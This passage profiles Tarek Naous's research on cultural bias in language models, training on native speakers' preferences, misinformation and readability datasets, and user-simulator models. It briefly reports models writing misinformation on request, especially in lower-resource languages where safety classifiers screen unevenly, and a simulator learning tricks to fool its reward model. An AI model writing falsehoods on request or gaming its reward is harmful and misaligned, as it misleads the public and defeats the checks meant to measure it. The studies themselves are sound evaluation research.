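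Part of the measured bias is therefore a failure of language processing. When a model misses an Arab town in Arabic but finds it in the English translation, it has probably failed to recognize an ordinary-looking word as a name, rather than shown a preference for the West. Western names seldom pose this problem in Arabic, so a test comparing the two groups will show a Western lead even if the model has no cultural preference. The same problem affects the CBS, which was worst for the most frequent Arab entities. More Arabic training text would not necessarily fix this, and a larger Arabic vocabulary might make it worse.

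Polysemy cannot be the whole explanation. Llama's Western lead was 14 points for women's names but less than one point for men's, although men's names such as Karim ("generous") are also ordinary words. Polysemy also does not explain why the CBS for food and drink stayed high in English, or why models wrote more often about poverty when a character had an Arab name. Naous and Xu left such associations for later work.

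The evidence is also correlational. Frequent words tend to have more meanings and are more likely to be single tokens, so the proposed causes tend to occur together. The counts come from mC4 because the developers of leading models do not publish their training data, which may differ from mC4. The models with large and small vocabularies also differ in size, design and training text. To settle the matter, researchers would have to train copies of one model that differed only in how they split Arabic, but Naous and Xu did not retrain any model. Their most convincing result is the gap between polysemous and other place names, because it appears within a single model, language and culture.

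### Misleading text about post-Soviet food

Training text can also mislead a model in ways that have little to do with polysemy. In *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025) introduced BORSch, a dataset of 1,147 dishes in Russian and 823 in Ukrainian. They extended CAMeL's method of searching web text for phrases that tend to come before an entity. For their main tests, they used 433 dishes from post-Soviet countries, with names in both languages, and asked Llama and Qwen where each came from.

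The models often named the country associated with the language of the question. For dishes that originate in both Russia and Ukraine, they tended to name Russia when asked in Russian and Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. They also did poorly on dishes from the Caucasus and Central Asia.

The team again used mC4 to look for a cause. For each dish, they counted the documents that mention it together with a country, and calculated

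$$r=\frac{\text{documents with the dish and a correct country}}{\text{documents with the dish and any country}}$$

Accuracy rose with the number of correct documents, but more steeply with $r$. A dish that is common in the training text can still cause errors if it often appears beside the wrong country. Lavrouk and his co-authors read 400 such mismatches in each language. In Russian and Ukrainian, many came from errors in extracting text from web pages, a problem they did not find in English. Others came from words with several meanings, irrelevant mentions of places or false claims about a dish's origin.

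Ukrainian had a further problem because many Ukrainians speak surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. In the Ukrainian text, 41 per cent of dish mentions used the Russian name. Models did worst on dishes whose Ukrainian and Russian names were about equally common. These findings have the same weaknesses as the CAMeL-2 analysis, and the web text dates from 2019, before the full-scale Russian invasion changed how Ukrainians use the two languages. Still, they suggest that cleaning the text developers already have may help more than adding text of the same quality.

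### Training on native speakers' judgements

The group tried to reduce the bias by training models on what native speakers prefer. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about culture in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, with 31,700 responses that native speakers rated from 1 to 10. Most questions came from existing datasets, but these had little on social norms and everyday habits, so native speakers who had lived abroad wrote 646 more, taking ideas from online posts about culture shock. One question is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film or the trailers start.

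For each training question, the team took the highest- and lowest-rated responses and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model by minimizing

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a response under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model. $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the new model stays to the original. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

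The team held back 150 questions per culture for testing. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 against human-written ones, and its scores correlated closely with those of native speakers (0.93). The table shows average scores before and after training.

| Model | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 5.33 → 5.85 | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.62 → 5.06 | 7.29 → 7.61 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
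| Llama3.1-8B | 3.30 → 3.87 | 3.78 → 4.89 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.11 → 2.39 | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, by up to 29 per cent. Guo and colleagues conclude that models with more cultural knowledge at the start benefit more. They argue that preference training can teach a model which of its answers people like, but cannot supply facts the model never learned. Mistral fits this account, as its score on Chinese entities started low and then fell. Llama does not fit, because it started well behind Gemma and Qwen yet gained the most points in all three languages. The results support a weaker claim, that a model needs some minimum of knowledge before this training helps much.

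Much of the gain in Arabic did not depend on cultural data. The team also trained the models on about 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of general preferences translated from English. This produced about three-quarters of the gain from CARE on average across the four models, and for Llama it matched CARE. But CARE used about a third as many examples and had a clearer advantage in Chinese.

More text in the right language made a much bigger difference. Another group had continued Llama's pre-training on Japanese text and then fine-tuned it to follow instructions in Japanese. The resulting model scored 5.69 on the Japanese questions, compared with 2.63 for the original, and CARE then added only 0.32. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) describes a similar finding by Ananthram and colleagues: image-interpreting models with more Chinese in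 their pre-training showed less Western bias, even when the prompts were in English. The 2024 explanation therefore still seems partly right, even though polysemy accounts for part of the Arabic results.

CARE has limits as a remedy. Only two people rated most of the Arabic responses. The team left out highly controversial questions, and Arabic speakers later disagreed most about Gemini and GPT-5 on questions of this kind. The team also did not measure the CBS, so it is unknown whether the training would make a model prefer Arab dishes in an Arab context.

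### Debate between simulated cultures

Tan and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the bias without training. They had GPT-4o play five people from different cultures, including a caterer in Amman and an urban planner in Amsterdam. Each answered the question, read the others' answers and revised their own to bring out common ground. The model then combined the five revised answers into one response. On CAMeL's 378 neutral prompts, GPT-5 judged 366 of the combined responses to have no cultural leaning, compared with 327 when GPT-4o answered directly.

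The difference is real when GPT-5 is the judge, but it might not hold with other judges. Tan and his co-authors also tested the method on 100 English questions of their own. With GPT-4o as judge, debate raised the share of unbiased answers from 60 to 94 per cent. With DeepSeek-R1 as judge, it lowered the share from 30 to 21 per cent. Because the direction of the change depends on the judge, these results cannot establish that bias has fallen. The team also ran each evaluation only once.

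Even a perfect judge would measure neutrality, which may not be what the user wants. An answer that mentions food from five regions has no cultural leaning, but it does little to help someone in Cairo decide what to cook. Such an answer would be wrong for CAMeL's other prompts, which call for an Arab entity. The method also takes 11 model responses to produce one answer.

### The missing definition

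The judges' disagreement is partly about what counts as bias, and critics have raised the same issue with Naous's work. In a survey of 20 papers from 2025, Bhandari objects that Naous and Xu give examples of cultural bias but never define it concretely, explain why it is harmful, or say how it affects users.

The objection is fair but incomplete. Naous and Xu measure bias exactly, by the CBS and by the difference in accuracy between Western and Arab entities. Other researchers can repeat both measurements without agreeing on a definition of bias. The 2024 paper had also given a reason for concern, which is that users may be upset when models represent their culture poorly in their own language.

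However, the two measures capture different things, and the findings about polysemy make the difference important. A model that cannot recognize Arab towns is biased, whatever the cause, if bias means working less well for one group, but the error only looks like bias if the term means favouring the West. Naous and Xu lean towards the second meaning when they write of a "perceived" bias, but their title and accuracy tests fit the first. The definition affects the remedy, because better handling of Arabic words could close the gap in accuracy without stopping the model from suggesting beer after prayer.

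## Research on misinformation, readability, privacy and simulated users

Between 2022 and 2024, Naous also helped produce five collections of text for training and testing models. He led only one of them, ReadMe++, according to the author lists on his ACL Anthology page, *Tarek Naous*.

### Datasets labelled by people

Zheng, Baheti and colleagues (2022), with Naous as third of five authors, built Stanceosaurus, a set of 28,033 tweets in English, Hindi and Arabic about 250 false or disputed claims from 15 fact-checking sources. Each tweet has one of five labels for its stance, meaning the writer's attitude to the claim. Models that had seen no labelled tweets in the test language reached an F1 score of 53.1 in Hindi and 50.4 in Arabic. In 2024 Lavrouk led an extension, with Naous as fourth of six authors, that added 3,874 tweets in Russian and Spanish. The F1 score was 43 in both languages.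 The team calls this on par with the original study, presumably comparing the same model, since the original's best scores were higher. At either level, models make too many mistakes to moderate posts without human review.

Two other datasets concern how hard a text is to read. For MultiSim, Ryan, Naous and Xu (2023) combined 27 existing collections in 12 languages into over 1.7 million pairs of complex and simplified sentences. With only a few examples in its prompt, the language model BLOOM wrote simplifications about as good as the reference versions. Naous then led the work on ReadMe++, a set of 9,757 sentences in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian, drawn from 112 sources and rated by people for difficulty. Models trained on these sentences performed better on new subjects and new languages.

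Dou, Krsek and colleagues (2024), with Naous as third of seven authors, studied what people reveal about themselves online. They marked about 4,800 disclosures in 19 categories and trained a model to find them. In a user study, 82 per cent of participants viewed the model positively, and their comments led the team to add a tool that makes a disclosure less specific, for example by changing "Im 16F" to "I'm a teenage girl". This rewriting moderately reduced privacy risks.

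With human labels, researchers can measure how closely a model agrees with the labellers and compare models fairly, but they can conclude little about anything outside the sample. Stanceosaurus cannot show how common misinformation is on Twitter, because the team started from claims that fact-checkers had already picked. A difficulty rating records how hard a sentence seemed to a rater, who may read much better than the person who needs the text. The 82 per cent figure shows that people liked the privacy tool, but it doesn't show that they would go on to reveal less.

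### GlobalLies: who gets protection from false stories

Stanceosaurus dealt with misinformation written by people. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026), with Naous as last author, tested whether language models would write misinformation on request. Its dataset, GlobalLies, has 440 request templates and 6,867 entities to put in them, covering 8 languages and 195 countries. The method resembles that of CAMeL, but the same templates exist in every language, so the researchers could vary the language of a request and the country it concerned independently.

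The models produced hundreds of thousands of texts. Human annotators judged some of them, and a language model did the large-scale judging. The models spread falsehoods substantially more often in many lower-resource languages. They also did so more often when the story was about a country with a low score on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines life expectancy, education and income.

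The result about countries is probably more reliable than the one about languages. A judging model may process lower-resource languages poorly and misclassify a muddled refusal as a false story, but this cannot easily explain differences between countries when the language stays the same. The reason for the country gap is less clear. Poorer countries tend to have less written about them, so a model may not recognize a story about them as false. Developers may also have trained models to refuse mainly the kinds of falsehood that worry people in rich countries. A correlation with the index is consistent with both explanations.

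Two common safeguards also worked unevenly. Safety classifiers, separate programs that screen a request before the model answers it, worked better in some languages than in others. Fact-checking systems that compare a claim with documents they look up were inconsistent across regions because much less information is available for some of them. The first problem looks easier to fix, since a developer can train a classifier on more languages but can't supply the local journalism and public records that a fact-checker needs. The study measured what models write and did not test how many people would believe or share it.

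### Training a model to play the user

During his Microsoft internship in 2025, Naous led a project on testing AI assistants in conversation. Most tests give an assistant one complete question, but real users often start with a vague request, add details later and make mistakes. Assistants do worse under those conditions. Paying people to hold thousands of test conversations is expensive, so researchers usually tell one assistant model to play the user while another answers.

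Naous, Laban and colleagues argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) that AI assistants are badly suited to simulating users, and they trained a model specially for that role. The conference version appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

Their training data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries. The team took the 478,498 English conversations and removed near-duplicates, including one prompt template that occurred in 81,196 of them. They then split the data so that no user appeared in both training and testing. This left 343,951 conversations for training.

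Developers normally train an assistant to predict its own replies from what the user has written. Naous and his co-authors reversed this, so that the model predicts the user's messages. It also receives a short statement of what the user wants, which GPT-4o wrote for each conversation. If $I$ is this goal, $c_t$ the conversation after $t$ exchanges and $u_{t+1}$ the user's next message, training minimizes

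$$L=-\sum_{t=0}^{K}\log P_\theta(u_{t+1}\mid I,c_t)$$

A conversation with $K$ user messages gives $K+1$ training examples, because the model must also predict a marker that ends the conversation. The simulated user needs a goal to direct it to a particular task, but the goals are deliberately vague because it would copy the text of a complete one.

The larger of the two resulting models, UserLM-8b, has eight billion parameters. The team built it on a version of Llama that had only been pre-trained. Starting from a version already trained as an assistant produced less natural messages, which suggests that assistant-like behavior is hard to remove. On conversations from a different collection, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the best model outside the project.

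### Why an assistant makes a poor user

Developers train assistants to be thorough, clear and agreeable, but few users have all three qualities. The team told GPT-4o to make occasional typos, write briefly and spread information over several messages, but these instructions changed its behaviour very little. The table compares GPT-4o with UserLM-8b and, where possible, with real users.

| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
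|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of human authorship, according to an AI-text detector (%) | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Share of words that overlap with the stated goal (%) | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Staying in the user's role (%) | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Sticking to the original request (%) | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

One test checked whether GPT-4o, simulating the user, stayed in that role. It asked a multiple-choice question, and when the assistant replied that it did not know the answer, GPT-4o usually tried to answer the question itself. Another test checked whether it stuck to its request. When the assistant suggested a different topic, GPT-4o accepted the change in 29 per cent of cases. It also almost never ended a conversation.

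The paper's results do not support the stronger claim in its abstract, that better assistants make worse simulators. GPT-4o did better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of six measures and worse on the other three. The larger of two Llama assistants also did better on three and worse on three, though some of those margins were tiny. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) supports the weaker claim that a better assistant is not reliably a better simulated user. It compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants on 165 tasks, and also found that simulated users gave more positive feedback than people did.

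### How far assistants' scores fell

Naous and his co-authors then had simulated users bring 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o, ten times each. GPT-4o solved 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. The team concludes that assistants struggle with realistic users and that earlier tests overestimated how well assistants perform.

The results by task type make this less certain. The table shows, in per cent, how much of the task the simulated user conveyed and how often the assistant solved it.

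| Task | Conveyed by GPT-4o | Conveyed by UserLM-8b | Solved with GPT-4o as user | Solved with UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 97.1 | 76.5 | 85 | 46 |
| Programming | 79.1 | 76.6 | 70 | 63 |

In maths, every piece of information was necessary, and UserLM-8b left out almost a quarter of it. An assistant can't reliably solve a word problem with a number missing. In programming, the two simulated users conveyed nearly the same amount of information, and the assistant's score fell by only seven points. Judging from the averages, maths made up about a third of the tasks but roughly 70 per cent of the overall drop. The seven-point drop in programming is therefore a better guide to the effect of realistic phrasing. Even this may be too high, because UserLM-8b added requirements of its own, such as a new name for the function, in 45 per cent of the programming conversations, compared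 with 1 per cent for GPT-4o.

For this experiment, the team also discarded UserLM-8b's messages of more than 25 words, because these tended to reveal the whole problem at once, and did not let the model end a conversation. The length limit made the model spread information over several messages, which is one of the behaviours the experiment presents as realistic. No real people attempted the same 65 tasks, so it is unknown whether 57.4 per cent is closer to what they would get.

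An independent study, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), found that simulated users generally write longer messages with fewer errors than real people and are more easily satisfied, but that UserLM came closer to real behaviour overall.

### Later simulators

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) showed that missing information was a serious problem. It counted a conversation as valid if it sounded natural, ended properly, avoided basic errors and conveyed at least 80 per cent of the task. By this measure, 13.0 per cent of UserLM-8b's conversations were valid, compared with 80.2 per cent of real conversations and 6.7 per cent of those from OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed mostly because it sounded unnatural. Half of UserLM-8b's conversations were valid when it had one piece of information to convey, but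 almost none were when it had seven. Gul and colleagues warn that a simulated user that omits requirements can make an assistant appear to have failed. Laban and Jennifer Neville worked on both papers, so this criticism comes partly from Naous's collaborators.

Their replacement, UserLM-2.0, reached 46.2 per cent. They first repeated Naous's training method on newer data that excluded single-message conversations, which alone brought the rate to 27.8 per cent. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The reward depended on both conveying the task and sounding like a real user. To judge how realistic the simulator sounded, they used a small model that they kept retraining to tell real conversations from simulated ones. Without this retraining, the simulator learned a few tricks that fooled the small model.

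Naous took a different direction. The 2025 paper had suggested that user models might also judge assistants, and by October 2026 he had tried this with colleagues at Google Research, which he lists as an affiliation alongside Georgia Tech. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained models to write a private assessment $z$ of the assistant's last reply before each new message $u$:

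$$P(z_{t+1},u_{t+1}\mid c_t)=P(z_{t+1}\mid c_t)\,P(u_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1},c_t)$$

The assessment includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note of any complaint. WildChat does not record what users were thinking, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the assessments from what each person wrote next. This is a weak point because most people moved on without giving feedback. Only 14 per cent of their messages contained a complaint, and 1 per cent contained praise.

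The team therefore also compared the ratings with those of real users in 909 conversations about mats or writing documents. The correlation was about 0.4 for all three model sizes. Untrained versions given only instructions scored between 0.24 and 0.34, and the difference between trained and untrained versions was not statistically significant for the largest model. The ratings are a rough guide to how satisfied a person would be.

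They were still good enough to train a small assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant met 28.8 per cent of the requirements in a set of test tasks before training and 41.4 per cent afterwards. When a separate judging model supplied the ratings, it reached 41.1 per cent but needed more than twice as much computation. An untrained simulator that gave its own ratings achieved 40.5 per cent with even less computation, so most of the benefit came from dropping the judge. Gemini also scored the final test, so the trained simulator's 0.9-point advantage over the untrained one could partly reflect Gemini's preferences.

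All of these simulators learned from English conversations, and UserLM-8b imitates a general user. In the 2025 paper, Naous and his co-authors note that English speakers in the Middle East often phrase requests differently from Americans, and they call for models of particular groups. They also advise researchers to keep working with real people in specialist fields such as law and science. In their ethics statement, they warn that UserLM-8b may produce toxic language because the model they started from probably had no safety training. They add that AI-text detectors often mistake its writing for a person's. They released it for research and hope that others will build better detectors.

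In a January 2026 copy of his website, Naous writes that he enjoys problems that "address societal challenges and promote global inclusion". His examples are bias and fairness, AI safety and multilinguality.
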